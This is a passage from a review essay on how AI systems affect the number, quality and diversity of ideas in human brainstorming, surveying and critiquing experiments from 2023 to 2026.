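A second measure, the distance in meaning between a player's ten guesses, did not change significantly for either people or Gemini. Li and colleagues conclude that people in hybrid chains explored more diversely, but only the count of unique words supports this.

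The rise in unique words may come from the counting method. People made about 500 guesses per hidden word in the all-human chains but only about 259 in the hybrid chains, where Gemini made the rest. A shorter list usually has a smaller share of repeats. If players picked at random from 600 equally likely words, 68% of 500 guesses would be different words, compared with 81% of 259 guesses. Unless Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of guesses, some or all of the rise could have occurred without any change in how people guessed. The evidence that people's own guesses became more varied is therefore weak.

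### A machine's discovery after the machines have gone

In hybrid chains, AI contributes throughout. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people keep a machine's discovery when only the first generation includes machines. The machines were small programs that learned by trial and error, not language models.

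The task was to choose ten moves through a network of links, each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because only they led to the 400-point links. People are reluctant to do this, and only one of 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. The programs, which could practise on 1,000 networks while a person practised on six, found it within minutes.

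Each of 30 populations had five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. All players in later generations were human. Each saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to watch and copy, without knowing whether that player was a machine. They then solved new networks, and the next generation could watch their solutions.

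In nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines, at least one person in every later generation used the best strategy. In the other six, people learned it and then lost it. In 14 of the 15 all-human populations, nobody found it. The strategy spread because about 87% of people chose to copy the highest scorer they could see. By the last generation of the populations that had started with machines, everyone's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

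The players' ideas seem to have converged to an extreme degree, with very little variety, since all the players learned from a few machines, directly or through earlier players. This convergence helped because the task had a best answer that people seldom found unaided but could recognise by its score.

### Why separate users and chains give different results

Youngblood and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing the novelty of one idea with the diversity of a set. They also distinguish experiments that pool the work of independent users from those in which people pass work on. They think the first kind measures individual work, while the variety of a whole population depends on which people and AI systems belong to it, in what proportions, and how they are connected.

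Much of the difference between the two kinds of experiment comes from what researchers compare AI with. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who could request GPT-4's ideas with writers who worked unaided. The unaided writers shared only the task, so their stories could vary freely, and a common source of ideas could only make stories more alike. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' control condition, people were already reading one another's ideas, which were becoming less varied. AI ideas added material from outside the chain.

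The same AI can therefore reduce variety in one design and increase it in the other. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people submit one idea each. Half think of something new, and the other half borrow a theme whenever they see examples. The AI mostly uses ten themes. When people in a chain see AI examples, half of the borrowers take their theme from the AI and half from earlier people.

| | Different themes without AI | Different themes with AI |
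|---|---|---|
| People working apart | 100 | about 60 |
| People in a chain | 50 | about 59 |

People working apart without AI have nothing to borrow, so all 100 of their ideas are different. When they can all consult the AI, the 50 borrowers share its ten themes, which lowers the total by 40 (first row). In a chain without AI, the borrowers only repeat themes that are already there, and adding AI examples raises the total by about nine (second row). The AI's range and people's readiness to borrow are the same in both rows. The chain with AI still has far fewer themes than 100 people working apart without it.

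Real chains fit this picture only in part, because few of them include the comparison in the table's upper left corner. Ashkinaze and colleagues had no condition without examples, and Shiiku and colleagues had none in which people wrote stories without reading a neighbour's. Their experiments show that AI can make a connected group's ideas more varied, but they don't test whether those ideas are more varied than those of a nominal group of the same people. Li and colleagues did include people working apart, whose guesses within a round were the most varied in meaning, but they measured the variety of each player's guesses, not of the players' pooled guesses.

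In a chatbot conversation, the AI's suggestions stay with one user, but in a chain they can reach many people. Ashkinaze and colleagues passed on the last few human ideas regardless of quality, so even a poor new idea stayed visible for a while. Li and colleagues passed on only the best guess, which by design removes most of the variety between rounds. In the 2002 exposure experiment, people who saw similar ideas stayed within a few categories, while those who saw diverse ideas covered more, so the mix of ideas a chain passes on should affect how varied later contributions are.

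Youngblood and colleagues cite research in which fully connected networks settled quickly on the same solutions, while partly connected ones kept enough variety to reach complex innovations. Everyone in a meeting hears every idea, so one that includes an AI may converge faster than the grid and the chains did.

Networks of GPT-4o alone lost variety and Gemini alone got stuck, but both did better when people kept supplying material. Ashkinaze and colleagues' AI ideas could not get stuck this way because ChatGPT wrote them all in advance, without reading the chain. A chatbot that reads the discussion and adds to it might follow the group's theme instead of changing it. According to Youngblood and colleagues, most AI co-creation tools produce something close to what the user has just proposed, and few contribute something distant from it.

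The experiments differ in whose ideas count towards diversity. Ashkinaze and colleagues left out the AI's own ideas, while Shiiku and colleagues' main measure included them. Including them is closer to what a group needs if it wants the widest possible list of ideas from any source. To study whether AI changes how people think, researchers need to leave them out. The experiments also measured diversity in different ways. Doshi and Hauser compared each whole story with the average of the others, Shiiku and colleagues compared vocabulary, and Li and colleagues used both the meanings of single words and a count of repeats. A "gain in diversity" in one experiment therefore can't be compared directly with a "loss" in another.

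*Whether there is one right answer.* In the word game, a chain should narrow its guesses as it gets close to the hidden word, and the human and hybrid chains did. Across the ten hidden words, the better these chains did, the less varied their guesses were. Gemini working alone showed almost no such pattern. Narrowing was a sign of progress because every guess came with a score. Library staff brainstorming ways to attract visitors have no score to show whether evening concerts are a better idea than lending tools. They have to judge for themselves which suggestions to develop, and the groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment chose ideas that were hardly better than their average one.

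## 2024 to 2026: AI as a member of a working group

In the chain experiments, contributors took part one after another, whereas in a meeting or group chat everyone is present at once. An AI system that joins in could affect any of the losses psychologists had found in human groups. A language model can write without waiting for a turn, but someone has to read the result. People may worry less about being judged by a program than by a colleague. They may also leave more of the work to it, or get stuck on its suggestions as they would on anyone else's.

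### An AI agent in a group chat

Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, added Koala, an agent running on the 2023 language model Llama 2, to groups that brainstormed in Slack, a workplace chat program. Eighteen employees of a large technology company worked in groups of three, and each group held three sessions on everyday topics, such as what to give away at a customer conference. One session had no AI. In another, Koala contributed only when asked, and in the remaining one it could also contribute unprompted. At the end of each session, the group picked three ideas to recommend to an imaginary client.

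Every participant preferred brainstorming with Koala, and the sessions with it produced significantly more ideas. But over 12 sessions, Koala proposed 124 ideas and the people proposed 47, about four per session from each group of three. The detailed analysis covers only the sessions with Koala, so it doesn't show whether the same people proposed more ideas without it.

Muller and colleagues report that 84 of Koala's ideas, or 68%, received no discussion. They also give 82 as the number of ignored ideas from all contributors, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong, but a large share of Koala's ideas was ignored either way.

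About a third of the 36 recommended ideas had started with Koala. Muller and colleagues describe this as a two-to-one advantage for human ideas, but that understates the difference because Koala had proposed far more ideas. Roughly one in ten of its ideas reached the final list, compared with about half of the people's. Koala's ideas may have been worse, people may have favoured their own, or nobody may have had time to read them all. The groups' choices are the only measure of quality, and they are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

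Both Koala and at least one person had worked on 28 of the 36 recommended ideas (78%), for instance by supporting or refining them, but on only 29% of the rejected ones. This could mean that joint work improves ideas, or equally that people comment on ideas they already like. Koala's own support was a poor guide to the group's choices, since it went mostly to ideas the group later rejected.

### Waiting for a turn

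Nobody has to wait for a turn in a typed chat, so Koala's ability to write at any moment did not save anyone a wait. Muller and colleagues mention production blocking only as a problem that earlier electronic tools had addressed. There is little direct evidence on whether an AI member reduces blocking. A good test would vary whether people have to wait, as Diehl and Stroebe did with their signal lights.

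In a spoken meeting, the benefit would probably be small, because a model that writes on a screen doesn't shorten anyone's remarks. It might help indirectly if it let a company hold smaller meetings, where fewer people compete to speak. If the model speaks aloud, people also have to wait for it to finish.

In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that spoke, in digital escape rooms where groups solve linked puzzles against the clock. Unlike brainstorming tasks, each puzzle has a correct solution, but the participants talked in one room, as in an ordinary meeting. Six groups of four each worked on three puzzles for up to 20 minutes, one without AI, one with an AI "peer" and one with an AI "facilitator", in an order that varied between groups.

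Every three minutes the peer, named Ava, announced "I have a thought!" and read out a suggestion. OpenAI's o3 model had generated these suggestions beforehand, and a smaller model linked each one to the group's recent discussion. People could also type questions to Ava. Ava did not have the solutions, and only about half of its suggestions connected the right clues. The facilitator, Fiona, proposed ways to divide the work, reminded people of the time and displayed short summaries of what they had just discussed, but offered no ideas about the puzzles.

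Groups scored highest with the facilitator and lowest with the peer. The average scores, which appear to be ranks among the 18 sessions with 18 as the best, were 14.5 with the facilitator, 9.3 without AI and 4.7 with the peer. Only the difference between the facilitator and the peer was statistically significant. Each agent's comparison with no AI narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so the study doesn't establish that groups did worse with the peer than without AI.

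The evidence on workload is clearer. People reported a significantly higher workload with the peer than with the facilitator or without AI. Some valued Ava's hints, mainly when the group was stuck, and one group credited them with most of its progress. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the peer disrupted the flow of work and encouraged people to rely on it too much. Their design cannot separate the effects of the interruptions from those of misleading hints. One hint was to read a row of coloured boxes as a binary number, which had nothing to do with the solution but did point people towards a useful clue.

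The facilitator's high scores are also hard to attribute to the facilitator itself. All six groups felt it had little effect on their performance, and 20 of the 24 participants said they forgot or ignored it as time pressure grew. Participants found its summaries repetitive or late, and one preferred to talk to whoever had made a remark. An agent that contributes briefly and infrequently can avoid interrupting a group, but people may then stop noticing it.

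### Doing less, or doing something else

Even people who work alone could free ride when a model supplies ready-made ideas, because their own effort may seem unnecessary. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* tests this by separating what a person contributes from what the person and the model produce together.

In that experiment, described in *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, Memmert and colleagues gave 75 students, nearly all from an informatics department, ten minutes to suggest ways of reducing food waste. Thirty-eight worked alone. The other 37 could get ideas from GPT-3.5 by clicking a button, which they had to do at least once. They could copy any ideas they liked into their own list. Each click sent the model the person's current list, so the suggestions could build on that list, and returned three ideas of up to 20 words each.

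Afterwards, everyone chose their four best ideas, and five judges rated these for novelty and value on seven-point scales without knowing which condition each idea came from. The table gives the average for novelty and medians for everything else.

| Measure | Person alone | Person with GPT-3.5, own ideas only | Person and GPT-3.5 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Number of categories | 3 | No significant difference from alone | 5 |
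| Novelty of the best ideas | 2.88 | No significant difference from alone | 3.40 |
| Value of the best ideas | 4.43 | No significant difference from alone | 4.90 |

In an experiment by Memmert and colleagues, students and GPT-3.5 together did better on every measure, but the model's suggestions did not lead students to think of more, better or more varied ideas themselves. Students with access to GPT-3.5 contributed slightly fewer ideas of their own, though Memmert and colleagues advise caution about this drop because it was smaller than their experiment could reliably detect. The gain in quality came largely from GPT-3.5's ideas, which judges rated as more novel and more valuable than the students'.

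People who asked for more suggestions also tended to have fewer ideas of their own (a correlation of −0.42). Asking may have used up their time or reduced their effort, but people who were short of ideas may also have asked more often.

Reading time could account for much of the drop. The students clicked 5.6 times each on average, which produced up to about 330 words of suggestions. Reading that many words at 240 words a minute would take 1.4 minutes, or 14% of the session, and judging the suggestions would take more time. The students copied 177 of roughly 620 suggestions, so they rejected most of what they read.

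Some comments do suggest that students made less effort. One wrote "I became lazy", and another saw no need to come up with new ideas when the AI was available. None of the students who used GPT-3.5 claimed full responsibility for their list, but those who had written more of it themselves felt more responsible.

Memmert and colleagues discuss these findings using the term smart loafing, which Stieglitz and colleagues introduced in 2022. It means putting less effort into work with a virtual assistant to save mental resources and work more efficiently. A free rider in a human group leaves more work for everyone else, but a person who lets a model list the obvious ideas harms nobody and may be sensibly saving effort for something the model does badly.

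The students' mental load did not differ significantly between the conditions, either overall or on any of the questionnaire's six scales, though it should have fallen if they were loafing in this way. Memmert and colleagues conclude that effort shifted from generating ideas to reading and choosing them. One student described the session as "more likely a reading task". With 75 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a smaller drop in load.

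Several students said that GPT-3.5 had inspired them, but students who reported more stimulation did not produce more ideas themselves. Their combined lists were longer and broader, and watching a list grow may have felt like being inspired.

The experiment compared a student working with GPT-3.5 to a student working alone. By the logic of the nominal group, it should also have compared the pair with two people who work separately and pool their ideas. Two students with five ideas each would have eight different ideas between them if two of the ten were repeats, which is about as many as the seven from a student with GPT-3.5. The comparison is rough because medians cannot simply be added, but it suggests that a second person could have matched this 2023 model on the number of ideas. A model is cheaper than a second person and easier to find at short notice.

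Free riding may also depend on how people see the AI. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw their AI partner as autonomous generated more ideas and rated them more highly. Memmert and colleagues cite studies of groups with several people in which a model's stream of ideas made it easier to continue and possibly reduced loafing. The button in Memmert and colleagues' own study may have encouraged a particular division of labour, since the model did nothing until the student chose to stop thinking and click.

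### Product teams at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, run as a series of one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The 791 participants, employees from research and development (R&D) or commercial jobs, worked on real problems from their own business units, and managers would see the best proposals. They therefore had more reason to care about the result than students listing ideas for ten minutes.

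The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist, who met by video. The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions, and people who used it had an hour of training first. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Experts rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing the conditions. In the table, quality is the difference, in standard deviations, from people who worked alone without AI.

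| Condition | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top tenth of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person with AI barely changed average quality. Pairs with AI had the most proposals in the top tenth, significantly more than people who worked alone without AI. Their lead over pairs without AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and their lead over individuals with AI fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

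The two-person advantage without AI does not contradict decades of research on brainstorming groups, because it comes from a different comparison. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared a pair with one person, as the Yale researchers did in their first comparison in 1958, rather than with a nominal pair.

If two employees each worked alone and the company kept the better proposal, that proposal would average 0.56 standard deviations above the solo average, assuming the proposals are independent and scores follow a bell curve. That is more than any condition in the table gained. However, part of the gain would be luck in the ratings, and the company would have to recognise the better proposal. Neither this calculation nor the experiment settles whether working apart is better or worse than working together.

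The AI also made proposals about 500 words longer, compared with an average of 381 words for people working alone. Long, polished text can impress judges, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because length and quality were unrelated among people without AI, and because AI also improved the five short ideas that people wrote at the start. The first argument is weaker, since proposals written without AI were seldom long enough to show how judges respond to twice the length.

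Dell'Acqua and colleagues capped the number of ideas at five so that AI could not win by producing more of them. Because of the cap, the experiment cannot show whether pairs lost ideas while one partner was speaking, or whether people produced fewer of their own ideas when AI was available.

### More balanced proposals, and more similar ones

Experts also rated how technical each proposal was on a seven-point scale. Without AI, commercial staff who worked alone tended to propose marketing-oriented solutions, and R&D staff proposed technical ones. With AI, both groups produced a similar mix of proposals. A specialist working alone with AI could thus propose kinds of solutions that normally require a colleague from another department.

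AI also changed the proposals that pairs wrote. Without AI, these clustered at the technical end or the commercial end, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute to one partner dominating, whereas most proposals written with AI fell nearer the middle. But elsewhere the researchers describe the pairs without AI as already producing balanced solutions, which is hard to reconcile with two separate clusters.

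Balanced proposals help when a product has to be both feasible and saleable. But a company's proposals may become less varied, because people with different jobs no longer start from different perspectives. Similarly, Dong and Yakura found that GPT-4o's metaphors made native and non-native speakers' writing hard to tell apart.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in an endnote that the AI-assisted proposals were more similar to one another in content, as measured with embeddings, than those written without AI. They also had GPT-4o solve the same problems without a person, using only the task instructions. Those solutions were far more alike than the AI-assisted ones, which remained closer to the work of people without AI. So people changed what the model gave them, even though many kept more than 75% of its sentences in their final text. Some kept none and used it only to help them think.

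As with other embedding results, shared phrasing probably explains part of the similarity, especially when so much of the text came from the model.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also argue that AI did not homogenise quality, because the gap between a person's best and worst initial ideas was about the same with and without AI. A similar gap in scores doesn't show that the ideas were equally varied in content, since five ideas scored from 3 to 9 could all be about refillable packaging.

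Fixation may have caused the growing similarity, but the experiment did not test for it. One of Memmert and colleagues' participants felt that the AI was governing their thought process, another that its suggestions set their focus in one direction, and a third had to make an effort not to get bogged down in its way of thinking. Others said it had shown them areas they had not considered. The students' own ideas covered about as many categories with GPT-3.5 as without it, so neither the narrowing nor the widening was strong enough to show up in that count.

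### Choosing among the ideas

In Girotra and colleagues' experiment, groups were poor at recognising their best ideas. The Procter & Gamble results suggest that AI makes people worse at choosing, although it could help by giving a second opinion. Pairs without AI developed the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for people who used AI and 20% for picking at random. People who used AI still developed better ideas, because AI had raised the quality of all five.

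Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that models tend to affirm whatever their users propose, whereas a human teammate may disagree. If people didn't think of an idea themselves, they may also understand it less well and so judge it less well. Both points are guesses, since the participants may not have asked the AI for help choosing ideas. The researchers caution that less friction is not always good for creative work, which fits Nemeth and colleagues' results with debating groups.

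People's confidence also didn't match their results. Participants with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average. Jourden and Heath showed that groups without AI usually overrate their work. People may be less willing to take credit for something a model wrote than for what their group achieved. The escape-room participants instead rated the peer well above the facilitator for improving their coordination, even though they scored lowest with the peer.

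### Fear of judgment and talk between people

None of the experiments at Procter & Gamble, in Slack or in the escape rooms varied the threat of being judged, so they give only indirect evidence on whether AI reduces people's fear of it. At Procter & Gamble, people rated feelings such as excitement, anxiety and frustration before and after the task. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, positive feelings rose by 0.46 standard deviations more for individuals with AI, 0.64 more for pairs with AI and 0.27 more for pairs without it.

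Negative feelings, including anxiety, fell by about 0.23 standard deviations relative to the same baseline for both individuals and pairs with AI. For pairs, this result disappeared after adjusting for experience and background. Less anxiety might make people readier to voice an odd idea, but the experiment didn't record ideas people kept to themselves. An interesting new tool and an hour of training could also have improved people's mood without changing how they felt about being judged.

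People can also enjoy the task and still feel less valued by the group. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) examines an experiment that Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published in July 2026. They compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The study did not count ideas because the task was to make a decision rather than to brainstorm. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, playing a fellow student named "Clever Lamarr".

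The AI wrote more than anyone else, but its messages added the least new information. Students in the mixed teams responded less to one another than students in the all-human teams, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. The effects appeared early in the session. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) also reports that an AI's effect carries over into how human teammates talk to each other.

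If the same thing happened in a brainstorm, it could weaken cognitive stimulation, which depends on people attending to one another's remarks. An AI that fills the chat with repetitive text can distract people from those remarks. The group may also leave much of the AI's text unexamined, as happened with many of Koala's ideas, which were never discussed. People who feel they have low status may also be less willing to risk a strange suggestion.

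Graffius, a teamwork consultant, accepts the findings for the conditions Nixon and colleagues tested but thinks their title claims too much. The mixed teams had two people and the others had three, so a student in a mixed team had only one human partner. The researchers used measures per student to reduce this problem, but a smaller human group changes a conversation even without an AI. A control condition with two students and no AI would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the smaller group.

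The sample was also small and mostly female, with only three men in the mixed teams, and the students were strangers who had one short session to get used to each other. Nixon and colleagues did not vary how much the AI wrote, so the link between its dominance and students' feelings is only a correlation. Students who felt ignored may have written less, which would have increased the AI's share of the chat. Limiting the AI's messages in some teams but not others would test whether the amount it writes affects how students feel.

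## 2025 to 2026: ways to use AI without narrowing the ideas

People who get ideas from AI tend to produce work that is better on average but less varied across the group. Since 2025 researchers have looked for ways to keep the gain in quality without losing variety. Different studies change when people turn to the model, what the model produces, what people are trying to achieve, or which part of the work they do.

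A remedy can succeed in a weak sense, by making ideas more varied than ordinary AI use does, or in a strong sense, by making them as varied as those of people working without AI. Not every experiment makes both comparisons.

### Thinking alone before using the model

Girotra and colleagues found that groups produced more than twice as many ideas when their members thought alone before meeting. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tried the same order with GPT-4 in place of the group. They asked 60 people, each working alone online, to come up with ideas supporting a claim, such as "urine makes a jellyfish sting worse." Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others had to write at least three ideas first.

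People who used GPT-4 from the start submitted ideas that overlapped more with its suggestions (0.899 against 0.648). Qin and colleagues calculated this score by measuring how similar each submitted idea was to every suggestion the person had received, squaring those similarities, adding them and taking the square root. The score therefore rises with the number of suggestions and can exceed 1. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores 0.6, but with nine suggestions it scores 0.9. People who had GPT-4 from the start may have asked it for more suggestions, which would raise their scores.

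The delay also lowers the overlap almost automatically, because people who started alone submitted 5.6 ideas on average and had written at least three of them before seeing any suggestions. The model couldn't influence those early ideas, but the experiment doesn't show that people thought more freely after they switched the model on.

People who used GPT-4 from the start produced slightly more varied individual lists than people who started alone and used it later, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Qin and colleagues did not pool the lists, so they could not tell whether people who used GPT-4 early repeated one another more. They also had no condition without AI and no ratings of quality. People who started alone felt more ownership of their ideas (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and submitted more of them, although the difference in number narrowly missed significance.

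### Getting more varied ideas from the models

Another approach is to make the suggestions themselves more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways to do this, using the MBA students' product ideas from 2021 as a benchmark. The table shows $D$, the average distance between two ideas in each pool. A higher $D$ means more variety.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
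| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, meeting needs that students had found | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, prompted step by step | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told to make ideas bolder | 0.575 |
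| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

*Newer models.* Most models gave more varied ideas than the GPT-4 of March 2023, and three came close to the students. The exception was OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, which kept proposing desk organisers. The newest model in the comparison dates from February 2025, so the ranking can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more recent model, reached only 75% of the diversity of unaided writers in Dong and Yakura's experiment with metaphors.

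*Pooling models.* One set in the comparison of models combined 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the only set of AI ideas that did not differ significantly from the students' in diversity. It was barely more diverse than the best single model's ideas, but the four models' own diversity scores averaged only about 0.74, and a user can't know in advance which model will be the most varied.

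The figures also suggest that pooling helps because ideas from different models are about as far apart as two students' ideas. About three quarters of the pairs in the pooled set combine ideas from two different models, and those pairs must be about 0.77 apart on average for the whole set to reach 0.763. Models may not differ this much on every task. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) cites research in which models from different companies converged on similar answers.

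*Changing the prompt.* Terwiesch and colleagues found that assigning GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.757. Random constraints, such as a product that has to fold flat to fit in an envelope, also helped. Adding random Shakespeare sonnets to the prompt made almost no difference, so variety in the prompt may need to be relevant to the task.

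Step-by-step prompting, in which GPT-4o drafted short ideas and then revised them to differ more, increased variety by only 0.019. Telling it twice in a row to make every idea bolder reduced variety because many of the products ended up scented. More eccentric personas and constraints, including Martians, made the ideas less like the students', but the ideas still clustered in new places.

*Needs found by people.* In another method, GPT-4o received 100 student ideas, identified the problem each one addressed and proposed ten other products for that problem. Terwiesch and colleagues then picked one of the ten at random. Much of the variety in this pool (0.739) comes from the students, who had already found the problems. The researchers recommend dividing the work this way, but no participants did so in the experiment. People who see a model's solutions might then notice different problems.

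These comparisons measure variety, not quality. A pool of ideas can become more varied by including worse ones, and customers did not rate the ideas these methods produced.

*Asking for many more ideas.* AI ideas cost almost nothing, so a company could also make up for their narrow range by generating far more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

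The average distance shrank by only an eighth when the number of ideas grew tenfold, which is too little to support Terwiesch and colleagues' description of this as approaching human-level coverage. If another tenfold increase brought the same drop, the average distance would still be about 0.41 with 10,000 ideas. Someone also has to choose among the ideas, and the groups Girotra and colleagues studied chose badly from fewer than 30.

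### Do personas reliably help?

Personas did well in the GPT-4o test, but Terwiesch and colleagues also report data from an earlier study in which random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. GPT-4 had proposed unmet needs in recycling and reuse, and businesses to meet them, with and without a random persona. With the persona, the average similarity between needs rose from 0.465 to 0.560 in one comparison and from 0.582 to 0.642 in another. Expert personas made little difference.

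*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) revisits Doshi and Hauser's story experiment using personas. Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories had become alike because GPT-4 wrote every plot from the same prompt, rather than because AI was used at all.

A model wrote profiles of ten invented authors who differed in cultural background, interests, thinking style and literary taste. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots as each author. On a similarity scale of 0 to 100, pairs of plots by the same invented author averaged 87.4, and pairs by different ones averaged 82.9. Thirty plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt averaged 91.0. All three averages are high partly because every plot was a very short adventure on another planet.

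The comparison with the original prompt exaggerates the effect of personas. Each persona wrote its plots in a single list, whereas Wan and Kalman ran the original prompt 30 separate times, and on an older model. Terwiesch and colleagues tested one idea per session and found that separate sessions alone make a model's ideas more alike. The difference between 87.4 and 82.9 is better evidence for personas, because the same model wrote all of those plots in lists.

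Participants then wrote stories with or without the persona plots. Writers who had the plots produced stories about as varied as those of unaided writers, and there was some evidence that the stories were more varied when each writer received only one plot. This is the strong kind of success, but the narrowing that the personas had to prevent was already small, and only a large experiment can show that a small effect has gone. Wan and Kalman compared the persona plots with no plots, so they also didn't show that ordinary plots would have narrowed these writers' stories.

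In *Towards AI as Colleagues*, Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built a chat in which one person brainstorms with several GPT-4o personas, who also respond to one another. After each message, the person can reply, let the personas continue or call in an AI facilitator. Twenty people used both this system and a single chatbot, and they rated their results with the personas as more novel and higher in quality. But people tend to overrate their own brainstorming in groups, and chatting with several personas could have the same effect.

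### Rewarding originality

People who take part in an online experiment usually have no reason to care whether someone else submits the same idea. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a reason. In one experiment 200 people wrote a short story, and in another 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half could use GPT-5 mini as they liked but had to use it at least once. Half of the people with AI and half of those without it were told they were competing for a bonus for the most original texts. The rest could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality.

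In the pitch experiment, AI users who were rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts than AI users who were rewarded for quality, on six of seven embedding measures. The story experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. All seven measures were calculated from the same texts, so they are not independent evidence. People who wrote without AI still produced the most varied texts overall.

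Participants made up much of the difference by editing. More than 80% of AI users in both experiments asked the model for at least one complete draft, and the first drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up". When people rewrote these drafts, those competing to be original kept less of the model's text. In their median pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the model, compared with 87% for people rewarded for quality. Story writers who competed on originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. People with more experience of AI kept more of its text, so their work was more alike.

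When writers competed on originality, a language model graded their pitches modestly lower on technical quality. But these pitches were also more varied than other pitches with the same grade, so worse writing doesn't explain all of the added variety.

Only a few people could win the competition, while everyone could meet the quality standard, so the gain might come from competing as much as from aiming for originality. The experiments were also more about writing than coming up with ideas, because Jo and Raghavan gave the story writers five minutes to plan without AI and told the pitch writers what features the camera had.

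### Showing people what a model usually says

Someone who wants to be original needs to know which ideas are common, and a single chatbot conversation doesn't show that. Khan and Wester built a tool that asks a model the same question 12 times, places the answers on a map by meaning, and shades the area where they cluster. The user can then move a slider to get an answer further from that area.

The slider works on the scores a language model gives to each possible next word. The tool runs a larger and a smaller model together, and calculates for each word $w$

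$$s(w) = s_{\text{large}}(w) - \lambda\, s_{\text{small}}(w)$$

where $\lambda$ is the slider's position, from 0 to 1.5. A word that both models favour loses much of its score, and one that only the larger model favours keeps most of it. The tool also penalises phrases that recur in the 12 answers and rules out words that the larger model considers very unlikely. Without that last check, the subtraction produces gibberish.

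In creative writing tasks, a strong setting ($\lambda = 1.2$) raised the average distance between the tool's answers and the centre of the usual answers from 0.27 to 0.50. The distance between the tool's answers to the same question rose only from 0.40 to 0.49, and this distance matters more for a pool of ideas. If many people used the same setting, their ideas might therefore leave one cluster and gather loosely in another, as those from Terwiesch and colleagues' eccentric personas did.

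Khan and Wester also showed the tool's answers to 16 people who regularly used AI for creative work. These people did not write with the tool, but each rated 12 texts without knowing how each was made. They rated texts from the strong setting as more useful and coherent than ordinary ones. The difference in originality narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The map was harder to use. Before Khan and Wester explained it, only four people understood that the shaded area marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A user who makes that mistake would move towards the common answers, so the map could increase the narrowing it is meant to prevent. Khan and Wester suggest a label making clear that the area shows how common answers are, not how good they are.

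### Choosing which part of the work a person does

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), from the team behind the hidden-word game, tested where in the writing process a person adds the most variety when AI does the rest. Chains of contributors wrote short stories in six steps: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. Each contributor saw the previous one's output. Stories from human-only chains were much more varied than those from chains of only GPT-4 Turbo (0.53 versus 0.19), but raters found them less creative (4.35 versus 5.10 out of 7).

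The researchers then had people fill one role in an otherwise AI-run chain. They measured diversity by comparing stories that different chains wrote from the same prompt.

| People's role | Diversity of the final stories | Change since the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 | −0.08 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 | Small rise |
| Revising | 0.401 | +0.23 |

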